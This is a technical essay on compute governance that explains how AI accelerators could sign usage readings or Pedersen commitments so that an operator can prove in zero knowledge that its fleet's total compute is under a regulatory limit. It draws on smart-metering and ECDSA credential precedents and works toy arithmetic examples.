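# Signed commitments or signed readings: how AI chips should report usage for zero-knowledge proofs of total compute

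## Proving a fleet's compute total from counters inside the chips

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months, and the arithmetic they do can be counted. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions. The EU's AI Act already uses this count, putting extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. But Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain has an independent technical way to check the figures developers report.

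A stricter check would take the count from the chips. Suppose each chip contained a counter that its owner could not alter and a secret key for signing the counter's readings. A company or a state could then prove how much computing its chips had done. It could do this by handing over every chip's log, but the logs would reveal far more than the total, such as when a training run began, how many chips it used, and how often it crashed. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a claim about secret data is true, can establish that the logged amounts add up to less than a limit and reveal nothing else. Designers have not yet settled what the chips should sign to make such a proof possible and practical.

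### The parties and the statement

The operator, which may be a cloud company, an AI developer or a government, runs the chips and produces the proof. The verifier, which may be a domestic regulator or a treaty partner, checks the proof. The chip is an AI accelerator, such as a data-centre GPU, that contains a usage counter and a signing key. For each stated period, the chip reports a number v, called its reading.

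The proof is needed because the verifier doesn't trust the operator. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do the same. An operator that wants to look compliant has the chips in its own building, so it can try to reset a counter, copy a key out of a chip or leave some chips undeclared.

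The operator, in turn, does not trust the verifier with its information. Companies want to protect their trade secrets, and militaries have more than trade secrets to protect. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that even the fear of leaks could push developers to race harder.

Both sides may also distrust the chip. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of any scheme that relies on features inside AI chips, and a state that buys chips from a rival's industry has reason to worry about what else those chips do. The chip's designers, for their part, have to treat the operator as an attacker with a laboratory and plenty of time.

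The statement to be proved is short. Let v(i,t) be the reading of chip i for period t, and let L be the limit. The operator wants to prove that

T = Σ v(i,t) < L

where the sum runs over every chip on an agreed list and every period, each exactly once, and where every v(i,t) is the number that chip i really reported for period t. The verifier knows the list, the periods and L. The readings stay secret, and so does T.

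Most of the difficulty is in ensuring that the numbers are real and that every chip is counted. An operator that can invent its numbers, or skip its busiest thousand chips, can report a total below the limit when the true total is above it. Even a perfect proof covers only the chips on the list. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from accounting for the known ones, and counters inside declared chips can't help with that search.

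### A fleet of 10,000 chips

Take an operator with 10,000 chips, each of which reports once a day for 30 days. That makes 300,000 readings. Assume that a chip can do 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak and averages 35 per cent of that. (Both figures are round assumptions, not measurements.) One day's work is then

10^15 × 0.35 × 86,400 ≈ 3.0 × 10^19 FLOP.

If the counter reports in units of 10^12 FLOP, each reading is about 3.0 × 10^7, and the 300,000 readings add up to about 9.1 × 10^12 units. The example limit is 10^13 units, or 10^25 FLOP. That figure is the EU's threshold for training a single model, but here it caps the fleet's total compute for a month.

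The operator complies with about 9 per cent to spare. Running flat out, the same chips would have reached 2.6 × 10^13 units, so the verifier cannot confirm compliance by counting chips. The fleet would exceed the limit at an average utilisation of about 39 per cent, so verification requires distinguishing 35 per cent utilisation from 39 per cent.

It is difficult to establish a fleet's compute total with instruments outside the chips. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) finds that a power meter can limit the computing an operator might be hiding only to within a range, partly because the energy used per operation varies. The paper lists tamper-resistant counters with hardware-attested output among the measurements that could narrow this range.

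### Hashes, signatures, commitments and proofs

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, or recover an unknown input from its hash except by guessing. Guessing is a danger with readings because they have few possible values. A daily reading in the example cannot exceed 8.6 × 10^7 units, so an ordinary laptop can hash every candidate in about a minute and find the one that matches.

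A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. In the arrangement O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip generates a pair of keys, keeps the private key inside and gives out the public key before any measuring starts. The chip then computes a signature from the private key and the data. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one digit of the data changes. The signature doesn't hide the data, and it confirms only where the data came from, so a chip with a doctored counter will still produce a valid signature on a false number.

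A commitment hides a number and prevents whoever made it from later claiming it was a different number. To make one, you combine the number with a secret random value and publish the result. One kind of commitment is a salted hash, which is a hash of the reading together with a secret random string. A laptop can't recover the reading by hashing every possible value, because it would have to guess the string too. A Pedersen commitment also hides and fixes a number, but you can multiply two of them to get a commitment to the sum of the hidden numbers, which you can't do with salted hashes.

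In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking such a proof takes milliseconds to seconds, and producing it takes most of the computation. Also according to the paper, the guarantee depends on cryptographic assumptions, whereas trusted hardware requires trust in a chip vendor. That advantage is smaller for a compute total, because the proof guarantees that the numbers were added correctly, but the numbers still come from a vendor's counter.

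A general-purpose proof system can handle a statement only after someone writes it as a circuit, which is a list of arithmetic conditions, called constraints, on the secret numbers. For example, the constraint b × (b − 1) = 0 forces b to be 0 or 1. The number of constraints roughly indicates how much work the prover must do. Checking a signature takes far more constraints than adding up readings, which takes very few.

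A range proof shows that a committed number lies between stated bounds. It is needed because the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a huge prime q, so numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. To prove T < L in the example, the operator shows that L − 1 − T lies between 0 and 2^44 − 1 by writing the difference as 44 binary digits and proving, with the constraint above, that each digit is 0 or 1. If T were equal to L, the difference would be −1, which wraps around to q − 1, a number of about 77 decimal digits for a typical q. That is too large to write with 44 binary digits, so the proof would fail. Wrapping would also let a dishonest operator lower the total by including a "negative" reading, so the individual readings need bounds too, either from a proof or from a chip that the verifier trusts to report only values in range.

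### Proposals for counting on the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sets out the fullest proposal, known as flexHEGs. The AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure beside a simpler "guarantee processor" with access to the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. The guarantee processors would issue receipts. If devices A, B and C contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, their receipts could be combined into one for X + Y + Z FLOP. That receipt could then be turned into a claim only that the result took less than L FLOP.

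The details stay private because trusted hardware adds the individual counts without revealing them. The scheme needs no zero-knowledge proof, but the verifier has to trust the guarantee processors to add correctly as well as to count.

A companion paper gives the procedure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, place the guarantee processor directly on the chip's data path and call the arrangement an Interlock. It works roughly like this:

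1. The accelerator goes through a power cycle, which clears any stored data.
2. The Interlock gives itself a new session number and sets its FLOP count to zero.
3. Whenever the chip sends data to another chip, the Interlock puts its whole log in front of the data, with one entry for each chip that has contributed.
4. The receiving Interlock adds any new entries to its own log, and for chips already there it keeps the higher of the two counts.

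Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running tally would reach 5,000, although the true total is 3,000. A log with a million entries would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators already exchange.

This machinery measures the work that could have influenced one particular output, such as a trained model, so it has to track data from chip to chip. It also has to stop an operator from passing off the results of an earlier run as fresh outside data. To prevent this, Petrie and Aarne suggest either hashing incoming data and having an auditor vouch for it, or imposing a delay of months. A fleet total requires none of this, because each chip counts its own operations once, wherever the results go. But the total doesn't distinguish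 a giant training run from a month of answering customers' questions. Petrie and colleagues do see a use for such accounts, since a developer could show that no forbidden training run took place by accounting for every workload and showing that together they use up the data centres' whole capacity.

O'Gara and colleagues come closer to the fleet total with what they call compute accounting. Meters on the chip would track clock cycles or some other measure of activity, and the chip would sign the measurements with its own key. AI chips already have performance counters for floating-point operations and memory traffic, but these exist for debugging, and the user can reset them. A secure meter would have to be one the user cannot alter, and its record would have to survive a power cut, or the operator could erase it by turning off the power. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but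 it writes too slowly and wears out too quickly to record every operation. They suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that holds enough charge for one last save when the power goes out.

They also think a fairly modest chip might be enough. The task may not need a trusted execution environment, which is a walled-off part of a processor that can run arbitrary programs in private. A small module for keys and signatures next to a secure meter might do. An authentic report from one chip gives little evidence of whether a fleet broke a rule, so they call for research into how whole networks of chips could report together. A zero-knowledge proof over signed readings is one possible answer.

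### What chips on sale in 2026 can do

Ansari gives on-chip metering the second-lowest of four grades, "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it works from power measurements. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the feature, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the world's chips to have it. Adapting the existing performance counters would be the cheapest route, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a determined adversary.

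Current hardware has this weakness. In February 2026, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues wrote in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that even NVIDIA's H100, a high-end data-centre GPU, has no sealed logging, and that anyone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The H100 does have a confidential-computing mode, which protects data during processing, but it is not designed to resist advanced physical attacks, and researchers have demonstrated cheap ways of breaking it. Monfared and colleagues therefore tested a method that does not rely on trusted counters. A remote challenger sends the GPU a heavy calculation and uses the response time to judge how busy the device is. They present the results as heuristic indicators of use, not as proof.

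NVIDIA's chips newer than the H100 come with more checking. NVIDIA runs a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence, whose cryptographic integrity check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to the news aggregator daily.dev. In a press release of 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said the service covered over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. It also announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the service, so that customers can verify the identity and location of their chips for American export-control audits.

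Proving a chip's identity and location does not prove how much it was used. Fleet Intelligence gathers utilisation figures through a program on the host computer, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. The signature serves a different purpose. In NVIDIA's description of its GPU Health service, the monitoring program uses certificates on the device to sign evidence that the GPU is intact. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)* likewise lists the integrity check and the utilisation graphs under separate tabs. Evidence that a GPU is genuine does not verify the usage figures that host software reports for it. When the service was still optional, NVIDIA stressed that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology. It is unclear whether a firmware change could make a Blackwell or Vera Rubin chip sign its own usage readings, and it seems safest to assume that engineers have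 yet to build this capability.

### Who does the rest

The secure counter does not exist yet, so its designers can still decide how much else to build into the chip. The chip has to count usage and sign something, or the verifier has no reason to believe the numbers. Hiding the readings, adding them up and proving that the total is under the limit could happen outside the chip.

The chip might sign a Pedersen commitment to its reading, so that anyone can multiply the signed commitments into a commitment to the fleet's total. Or it might sign the plain reading, and the operator would prove inside a circuit that the signatures on its hidden readings are valid. Signing commitments requires more work from the chip, whose design takes years to change once it is in silicon, while signing plain readings requires more from the operator's machines, which in the example must prove that 300,000 signatures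 are valid. Any work left out of the chip falls either to the operator, who may have reason to cheat, or to the verifier, who may want to learn more than the total. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two methods on AI chips. The nearest evidence comes from electricity meters, cameras that sign their photographs and digital identity schemes.

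## The case for chips that sign Pedersen commitments

If every chip signs a Pedersen commitment to its reading, the verifier can check the signatures with ordinary software, because the signed data do not reveal the readings. The operator then has to prove only one fact about the product of all the commitments. For a given limit, that proof is the same size whether the fleet has ten chips or 10,000.

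### The protocol

Before any measuring starts, the operator and the verifier agree on a group of prime order q and on two of its elements, g and h, which every chip must use. The verifier also receives the chips' public keys. The protocol then runs as follows:

1. At the end of a period, the chip takes the reading v from its counter and generates a random blinding value r.
2. The chip computes C = g^v · h^r and signs C together with its own identity and the period.
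3. The chip passes v, r, C and the signature to the operator.
4. The operator sends C and the signature to the verifier, and keeps v and r.
5. When the last period is over, the verifier checks every signature in the clear and makes sure there is exactly one commitment for each chip and period.
6. The verifier multiplies all the commitments together. The product is a commitment to the total T, and its blinding value R is the sum of all the r's.
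7. The operator proves that the number inside the product is less than L.

Finally, the verifier divides g^(L−1) by the product to get a commitment to L − 1 − T, without needing to know T. The operator, who knows T and R, then supplies a range proof that L − 1 − T is not negative. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) uses the same step to let one AI agent show another that a secret value is within a public cap. In the example fleet, the verifier would check 300,000 signatures, which is routine for a server, and the operator would produce one range proof.

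Each signature covers the chip's identity and the reporting period, so an operator cannot submit a low-usage period's commitment twice or substitute an idle chip's commitment for a busy one's. The chip must also make the commitment itself. If it signed the plain reading and left the commitment to the operator, the verifier could not connect the commitment to the signature unless the operator proved the connection inside a circuit.

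### A toy example

Groups used in practice have numbers of about 77 digits, but the arithmetic also works with multiplication modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. With g = 2 and h = 3, the powers of each return to 1 after 11 steps, so q = 11.

One chip has a reading of 3 and picks the blinding value 5. Its commitment is 2^3 · 3^5 = 1,944, which leaves a remainder of 12. Another chip has a reading of 4 and picks the blinding value 2, so its commitment is 2^4 · 3^2 = 144, which leaves 6. The verifier sees only 12 and 6, and multiplies them to get 72, which leaves 3.

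The operator knows that the readings and the blinding values each add up to 7. 2^7 · 3^7 = 279,936, which also leaves a remainder of 3. The product of the two commitments is therefore a commitment to the sum of the two readings.

Now let the limit be 10. The verifier divides 2^9, which leaves 6, by the product 3 and gets 2. This is a commitment to 9 − 7 = 2 under the blinding value −7, which is 4 when numbers wrap around at 11. As a check, 2^2 · 3^4 = 324, which leaves 2. The operator's range proof is about the number inside this commitment.

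The verifier can't work backwards from the 12 to the reading. A reading of 4 with a blinding value of 9 would also fit, because 2^4 · 3^9 leaves 12 too. Every possible reading from 0 to 10 has exactly one blinding value that would produce 12. The same holds in a full-sized group, so no amount of computing power can extract a reading from the commitment alone.

If the operator could find the second way of opening the 12, it could pass off a 4 as a 3. In the toy group the second way is easy to find, because 3 is the eighth power of 2 modulo 23. Anybody who opens one commitment in two ways can calculate which power of g equals h. In a full-sized group, nobody knows a feasible way to find that power, provided that whoever chose g and h did not know it from the start.

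So the hiding is unconditional, but the binding holds only while nobody can find the power. A large quantum computer could find it, which would allow false openings from then on, although old readings would stay hidden. Petrie and Aarne would like the public-key cryptography in their guarantee processor to withstand quantum computers. A Pedersen commitment does not meet that standard, whatever signature scheme the chip uses.

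### Electricity bills without the readings

The design comes from electricity metering. Around 2010, European and American utilities were installing smart meters that report consumption every 15 or 30 minutes, so suppliers could charge different rates at different times of day. The reports also show when a family gets up, whether they shower in the morning and how long the television is on. Privacy objections stopped the roll-out in the Netherlands.

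*Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2011) proposed putting a small computer in the home between the meter and the supplier. The computer calculates the bill and keeps the readings. It needs no special protection, because the supplier can check its result. The meter corresponds to the AI chip, the computer to the operator and the supplier to the verifier.

The meter takes a day's readings, 96 in all, and makes a Pedersen commitment to each. It signs the batch of commitments together with the number of the first time slot, and sends everything to the household's computer, including the readings and the blinding values. The computer fetches the tariff, a price t(k) for each time slot k, and calculates

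P = Σ t(k) · v(k) and r′ = Σ t(k) · r(k).

P is the bill. The computer passes P, r′, the commitments and the signature to the supplier, who checks the signature and then tests whether

Π C(k)^t(k) = g^P · h^r′

where Π means that the terms are multiplied together. The test works because raising a commitment to the power t multiplies both the hidden reading and its blinding value by t. With the toy commitments and prices of 2 and 1, the bill is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and r′ is 2 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 12. The left side is 12^2 · 6 = 864 and the right side is 2^10 · 3^12, and both leave 13.

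A compute total needs no prices, but the same property could still be useful. If a treaty counted operations on one type of chip at half weight, the verifier would apply the weights to the commitments, and the chips would not need to change.

Jawurek and colleagues prove by contradiction that the household cannot cheat on the sum. The meter signs the individual commitments, so the computer cannot forge them, and their weighted product is a commitment to the true bill. If the computer could get the supplier to accept a different bill, it would have opened one commitment to two different numbers, which the binding property rules out. The same argument applies to chips, but it covers only what happens after the meter signs, so it does not rule out a false reading.

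The billing and compute versions differ in what the verifier may know. The supplier has to learn the bill, so the household hands over P and r′. *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering* argues that r′, the summed blinding value, reveals no more about the individual blinding values than the bill reveals about the individual readings. An operator that wants to keep T secret must also keep R secret. Given R, the verifier could divide h^R out of the product, leaving g^T, and then search for the total. With fewer than 10^13 possible totals, a well-known shortcut would need only a few million steps. The compute version therefore ends with a range proof. An operator willing to disclose its total could hand over T and R and would need no zero-knowledge proof.

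### Does the meter's hardware have to change?

In the protocol by Jawurek and colleagues, the meter's trusted platform module, a security component that holds the meter's keys and signs its data, also has to calculate the commitments. This doesn't quite fit their claim that the scheme requires no changes to the meter's hardware and only small changes to its software, so the scheme is a less encouraging precedent for chip designers than that claim suggests.

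This matters because, as they explain, developing and verifying a secure module is expensive, so manufacturers keep its functions to a minimum. They reject calculating the whole bill inside the module for that reason, but their own scheme also adds to its functions, though by less. The claim holds if the module in a given meter can already do this arithmetic or can get the ability through a software update. They ran the meter's side of the protocol on a laptop processor rather than a meter, and expected that real meters, though much slower, would finish within the day.

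An AI chip should probably make the commitment inside its protected part, next to the counter and the signing key. If ordinary software on the host computer made the commitments, the operator could commit to any number it liked.

### Keeping the device simple

Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, developed a similar scheme at the same time and argued for it more fully. They wanted the tamper-resistant part of the meter only to certify readings. Everything that might change later, such as the tariff or the billing software, would stay outside it.

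Their meter numbers its reports consecutively. It signs each number together with two commitments, one to the consumption and one to other relevant information, such as the time of day. The customer can then calculate the bill with any device and software, because the supplier checks the result without having to trust the program. A new tariff requires new software on the customer's side, but the meter does not have to be changed or recertified. They compare this to "software independence" in electronic voting, the principle that an undetected software fault should not be able to change the result.

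This is probably the best argument for the design in AI governance, where chips take years to develop but limits can change quickly. If regulators halved the limit, changed the weights, or wanted weekly totals as well as monthly ones, chips already in data centres could go on signing the same commitments. The guarantee processor that Petrie and Aarne describe would instead check rules on the device and sign a certificate of compliance. Ideally, it should accept authorised updates, keep reliable time and be powerful enough to double-check part of the accelerator's work. It could also enforce far more than a compute total, so the simpler commitment-signing chip is better only if the verifier wants just a total.

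The commitments also allow spot checks. In Rial and Danezis's protocol, the supplier can ask about a particular report, and the customer can open that commitment without opening any others. A verifier with doubts about one chip on one day could likewise ask the operator to open the matching commitment, and the operator could not substitute a different number.

Some rules are harder to check than a sum. When the tariff is public and sets a fixed rate for each time slot, the supplier can do the whole check by combining commitments, much as in the protocol of Jawurek and colleagues. But suppose the first 3 units cost 2 each, the next 4 cost 5 each and any further units cost 8 each. A household that uses 9 units owes 3 × 2 + 4 × 5 + 2 × 8 = 42, and the rate now depends on the usage it wants to hide.

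Rial and Danezis deal with this by having the supplier sign every line of the tariff table. For each reading, the customer proves in zero knowledge that it has a signed line matching the hidden consumption, and that the hidden price follows from that line. In their tests, at the higher of two security settings, this took the customer's computer about 10,000 times as much work per reading as the simple protocol. Checking a compute limit for a whole fleet requires only a sum and one comparison at the end, so it avoids this extra work on each reading.

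Microsoft, where Danezis worked, promoted the idea outside research. Its one-page summary, *Privacy-Preserving Metering for Smart-Grids*, suggests using it for road tolls, pay-per-mile car insurance and software licences. The company also produced a guide for meter manufacturers, *Privacy-friendly smart metering* (2016).

### From one meter to many chips

These billing schemes add up one meter's readings over time. The multiplication also works on commitments from different devices, as long as they all use the same g and h. In electricity, though, the devices belong to different households, which should not learn each other's consumption, so nobody can add up all the blinding values.

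In *Privacy-friendly Aggregation for the Smart-grid*, Kursawe, Danezis and Kohlweiss show how to compute the total electricity use of a group of homes, so that a utility can compare it with a meter on the line that supplies them and detect theft or leaks. They hide each reading by adding a secret number, called a mask, and choose the masks so that they add up to zero. Suppose three homes have readings of 3, 4 and 5 and masks of 10, −4 and −6. The homes publish 13, 0 and −1, which add up to the true total of 12, but none of the published numbers reveals a reading.

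Agreeing on masks that cancel takes some work. In the least demanding of their four protocols, every pair of meters derives a shared secret from each other's public keys. In each round, one meter adds a number derived from this secret and the other subtracts it. Every meter therefore needs the public key of every other meter in its group, and a group of 10,000 would have about 50 million pairs.

A household could still cheat by masking a false reading. To prevent this, Kursawe and colleagues use the signed commitments of Rial and Danezis. The meter signs a Pedersen commitment to its reading, the customer's computer masks the reading, and the computer then proves in zero knowledge that the masked number contains the committed reading. This works for three of their protocols. The protocol with the lowest overhead relies on hash functions, which are awkward to handle in zero-knowledge proofs,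 so Kursawe and colleagues would run it inside the meter.

A fleet with a single operator needs none of these masks, because the operator already has every reading and every blinding value. It is like one electricity customer with 10,000 meters, so in this respect the problem is easier for AI chips than for electricity. The masks would become useful again if a government wanted a combined total for several cloud companies that keep their figures secret from one another, but the group would then consist of a handful of companies rather than thousands of chips.

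More devices do make it harder to ensure that no report is missing. Rial and Danezis point out that their scheme works only if the supplier knows how many reports to expect, since a customer could otherwise leave some out and pay less. If the number varies, they suggest that the meter sign a count of its reports at the end of the billing period. This would be simpler with chips that report on a fixed schedule. The verifier in the example expects 300,000 commitments, and an idle chip still has to send a commitment to zero.

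However, a broken chip sends nothing, which lowers the total, and in a fleet of 10,000 some chips will break every month. Missing readings cause a different problem in electricity metering. Kursawe and colleagues note that when one home in a group opts out, the utility can subtract the others' total from the line meter's figure to find exactly what that home consumed.

A verifier could handle each missing report by assuming that the chip did the most work it can do in a day, m, which is 8.64 × 10^7 units in the example. It would multiply the product by g^m, which is a commitment to m with a blinding value of zero, so the rest of the protocol stays the same. If the chips with missing reports would otherwise have worked at the average rate, the example operator could lose about 16,500 reports, or 5.5 per cent of them, before the assumed maximums pushed its total over the limit. This remedy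 does not come from the metering papers, and nobody seems to have tried it on real hardware.

### The nearest proposals for AI hardware

There appears to be no published proposal for AI chips that sign additive commitments to their usage. The closest precedent is a patent application, *Privacy-Preserving Metering with Low Overhead* (Danezis and Kohlweiss, 2012), which extends the electricity scheme to cloud computing. It describes a meter that monitors a customer's use of "CPUs, GPUs or other processors" and issues certified readings or certified commitments to the readings, so that the customer can prove its bill is correct without revealing the details.

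The design in the patent application is technically almost the same as the one for AI chips, with a bill in place of the compute total. But there the cloud provider controls the processors and checks a remote customer. In compute governance, the party being checked holds the processors, so the meter needs much stronger protection.

McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Penrose*, designed a system that collects performance data from GPUs around the world for chip designers. Each user's machine encrypts its counter readings with Paillier encryption, which, like Pedersen commitments, lets a server add numbers it cannot read. Only the chip designer can decrypt the sum. In simulations of 100,000 GPUs, one rented server costing about $6,000 a year could handle all the additions, which suggests that addition is no obstacle for a fleet of this size. The system needs no changes to the GPUs,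 but McDougall and colleagues assumed that everyone follows the protocol, and nothing in the system would stop an operator from encrypting a false number.

Work on verifying AI development has so far mostly used hashes. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the verifier receives signed hashes of evidence about the operator's computing and later picks some of that evidence at random for inspection in a secure environment. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026) have the developer publish hashes of intermediate results during training. The developer's later zero-knowledge proofs about randomly chosen steps must match those hashes. They name compute thresholds as the most immediate use. Both schemes check samples of a computation and don't need to add anything up, so hashes suit them.

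Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues also avoid special chips because of the time they would take. They estimate that custom silicon fit for verification would take six to ten years to reach regulators, while a proof of concept of their own scheme would take about three. The longer wait counts against any design with a secure counter in the chip, whether the chip signs commitments or plain readings.

### Who chooses the blinding values

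In the basic protocol, the chip must send a blinding value with every reading. Rial and Danezis avoid this by having the meter and the customer share a secret key, from which both derive the blinding values. The meter then sends only its readings and one signature per batch, and the customer recalculates the commitments that the signature covers. A chip could do the same with its operator, and its reports would be hardly longer than without commitments.

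But anyone else who knows how the device generates its blinding values can recover the readings. Rial and Danezis say that their main protocol fails if the supplier has tampered with the meter before installing it. For example, the supplier could choose the starting value of the meter's random number generator, and would then know every blinding value it will produce. With so few possible readings, the supplier could find each one by trying every possibility. An operator that buys its chips from a rival country has the same worry.

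Their remedy is for the meter to sign the plain readings and for the customer to make the commitments, using its own random numbers. The customer then proves in zero knowledge that the meter signed the committed readings, without showing the supplier the signatures. This adds work for the customer, which must prove that it holds a valid signature for every reading.

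## The case for chips that sign plain readings

The second design gives the chip less to do. At the end of each period, the chip writes its identity, the period and the reading into a short record, signs it, and passes the record and signature to the operator. The operator keeps both secret and proves in zero knowledge that it holds a correctly signed record for every chip and period, and that the readings add up to less than the limit. The chip makes no commitments, so the operator's computers supply the randomness that hides the readings, as in Rial and Danezis's remedy for tampered meters.

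Signing a short record is close to what NVIDIA's recent GPUs already do when they sign evidence that they are intact. Engineers would still have to build the secure counter, but they wouldn't have to add any new cryptography.

Everything else is software, which the operator and the verifier can replace. As with signed commitments, a new rule needs no change to the chips. If somebody finds a flaw in the proof system, the operator can install a new program and run it on the same signed records, including those from last year.

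### Hardware that is hard to change

The argument for leaving the hardware unchanged comes from digital identity. A phone can hold a digital driving licence, and a website may need to know only that the owner is over 18. Cryptographers have long had signature schemes designed for proving such a fact without revealing the rest of the licence, but hardly anyone has deployed them. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, attribute much of this to hardware. To stop people copying licences, issuers tie each one to a key in the phone's secure element, a tamper-resistant module that must produce a signature whenever the owner shows the licence. These modules are hard to change once the phones are in use, and they support only older standard schemes such as RSA and ECDSA. Frigo and shelat also gathered from informal interviews that many of the offices that issue licences are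 unwilling or unable to replace their signing equipment.

*ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (2025), a talk, estimates that changing a phone's secure element and the system software above it takes about five years. Its design therefore leaves the devices unchanged and puts all the new cryptography into the proof.

The argument is weaker for AI chips in one respect: the phones are already in use, whereas a secure usage counter has to go into new chips anyway, and its designers could add Pedersen commitments at the same time. But once the new chips are in data centres, they are as hard to change as phones. And if a firmware update could ever make today's chips sign their own usage, a plain record would probably be the easiest format to implement.

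### From signed records to a total

Suppose each record is 16 bytes long, with four bytes for the chip's number, four for the period and eight for the reading. The verifier already has the chips' public keys, and the records and signatures are hidden inputs to the circuit. The circuit has one slot for each chip and period, which makes 300,000 slots in the example fleet, and in each slot it does the following:

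1. It parses the hidden record into a chip number, a period and a reading v.
2. It hashes the record with SHA-256, a standard hash function, to get a number e.
3. It checks that the hidden signature is valid for e under a public key Q.
4. It checks that Q is the key on the agreed list for this slot's chip, and that the chip number and period in the record match the slot.
5. It checks that v lies between 0 and m, the most work a chip can do in one period.
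6. It adds v to a running sum.

After the last slot, the running sum is T, and the circuit compares it with L using the 44-digit range proof described earlier.

Nobody seems to have built this circuit for AI chips, but Frigo and shelat have built a similar, more complicated one for driving licences. It hashes the licence, checks the issuing state's signature on it, finds the entry for the owner's age, checks the licence's validity dates, and then checks a second signature that the owner's phone has just made.

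Several of these steps are easier for a chip's record than for a licence. A licence is a nested document in a format called CBOR, so the circuit has to establish which entry belongs to which part. The phone, which plays the operator's role, supplies the positions of the entries as hints, and the circuit checks them. In a chip's 16-byte record, every number has a fixed place, so parsing involves little more than reassembling each number from its bytes.

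There is also less data to hash. SHA-256 processes a message in 64-byte blocks, and the last block holds up to 55 bytes of the message. The record fits in one block, while the 2,231-byte licence in the talk takes 35. A chip's circuit also needs to check only one signature per record, because the verifier can check the manufacturer's certificates for the chips' keys in the clear before measuring starts.

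The check against the list is simple because the verifier may know which chip belongs to which slot, and only the reading has to stay secret. An operator that wanted to hide the order of the chips would have to prove that each key is somewhere on the list. With a hash tree over 10,000 keys, each proof would add about 14 hashes per reading.

The range check is partly redundant, since an eight-byte number can't be negative and the sum of 300,000 such numbers is too small to wrap around. It would still catch a broken counter that reported an impossible amount of work.

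A missing report can count as m here too. The circuit could let the operator set a hidden switch in any slot that turns off the signature check and adds m instead of a reading. The operator would gain nothing by misusing the switch, because it could only raise the total. Unlike in the version with commitments, the verifier would not see which reports were missing.

### The signature equation

ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, works with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of coordinates that satisfy a fixed equation. You can add two points to get a third, and k·G means the sum of k copies of the point G. Pedersen commitments often use the same kind of group, though their formula is usually written with multiplication instead of addition. The coordinates are remainders modulo a prime p, while multipliers such as k are remainders modulo another prime n, the number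 of points in the group.

The chip has a private key d and a public key Q = d·G. To sign a record with hash e, it picks a fresh random number k, calculates the point K = k·G and takes x, the first coordinate of K, modulo n. It then calculates s = (e + x·d)/k modulo n. The signature is the pair (x, s). To verify it, you calculate

(e/s)·G + (x/s)·Q

and accept if the first coordinate of the result, modulo n, is x. This works because the expression equals ((e + x·d)/s)·G, which is k·G, the chip's point K.

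Division is awkward in a circuit, so Frigo and shelat multiply everything by s and check that

e·G + x·Q = s·K.

The signature contains only the first coordinate of K, so the prover supplies the second as a hidden input, and the circuit checks that K is on the curve.

The curve y² = x³ + x + 6 with coordinates modulo p = 11 is small enough to try this by hand. It has n = 13 points, counting the zero point. Let G = (2, 7) and let the private key be 3, so Q = 3·G = (8, 3). To sign e = 5 with k = 4, the chip calculates K = 4·G = (10, 2), so x = 10, and s = (5 + 10 × 3)/4, which is 12 modulo 13. On the left of the equation, 5·G = (3, 6) and 10·Q = (10, 2), which add up to (10, 9). On the right, 12·K is also (10, 9).

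On a real curve, the multipliers e, x and s have 256 bits each. The circuit goes through all three together, one bit position at a time. At each step it doubles a running point and adds one of eight precomputed combinations of G, Q and K, chosen by the three current bits. The prover supplies the running point after every step, so the circuit can check all the steps in parallel, which keeps it shallow.

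### Two kinds of arithmetic

Most of this work is multiplying coordinates modulo p. A proof system also calculates modulo a prime, but usually a different one, which its designers picked for speed. In the toy curve, the square of 9 is 4, because 81 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11. A proof system that works modulo 97 gets 81 instead. To show that the square is 4 in the toy curve, the prover has to supply the quotient 7 and the remainder 4, and prove that 81 = 7 × 11 + 4. It also has to prove that the remainder is less than 11, because otherwise it could claim a quotient of 6 and a remainder of 15.

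Real curves take more work, since the product of two 256-bit numbers is usually too big for the proof system's prime. The circuit has to cut each number into pieces, multiply the pieces and track the carries. Frigo and shelat estimate that emulating the curve's arithmetic this way takes 40 to 100 times as many operations.

### The general recipe and its early reputation

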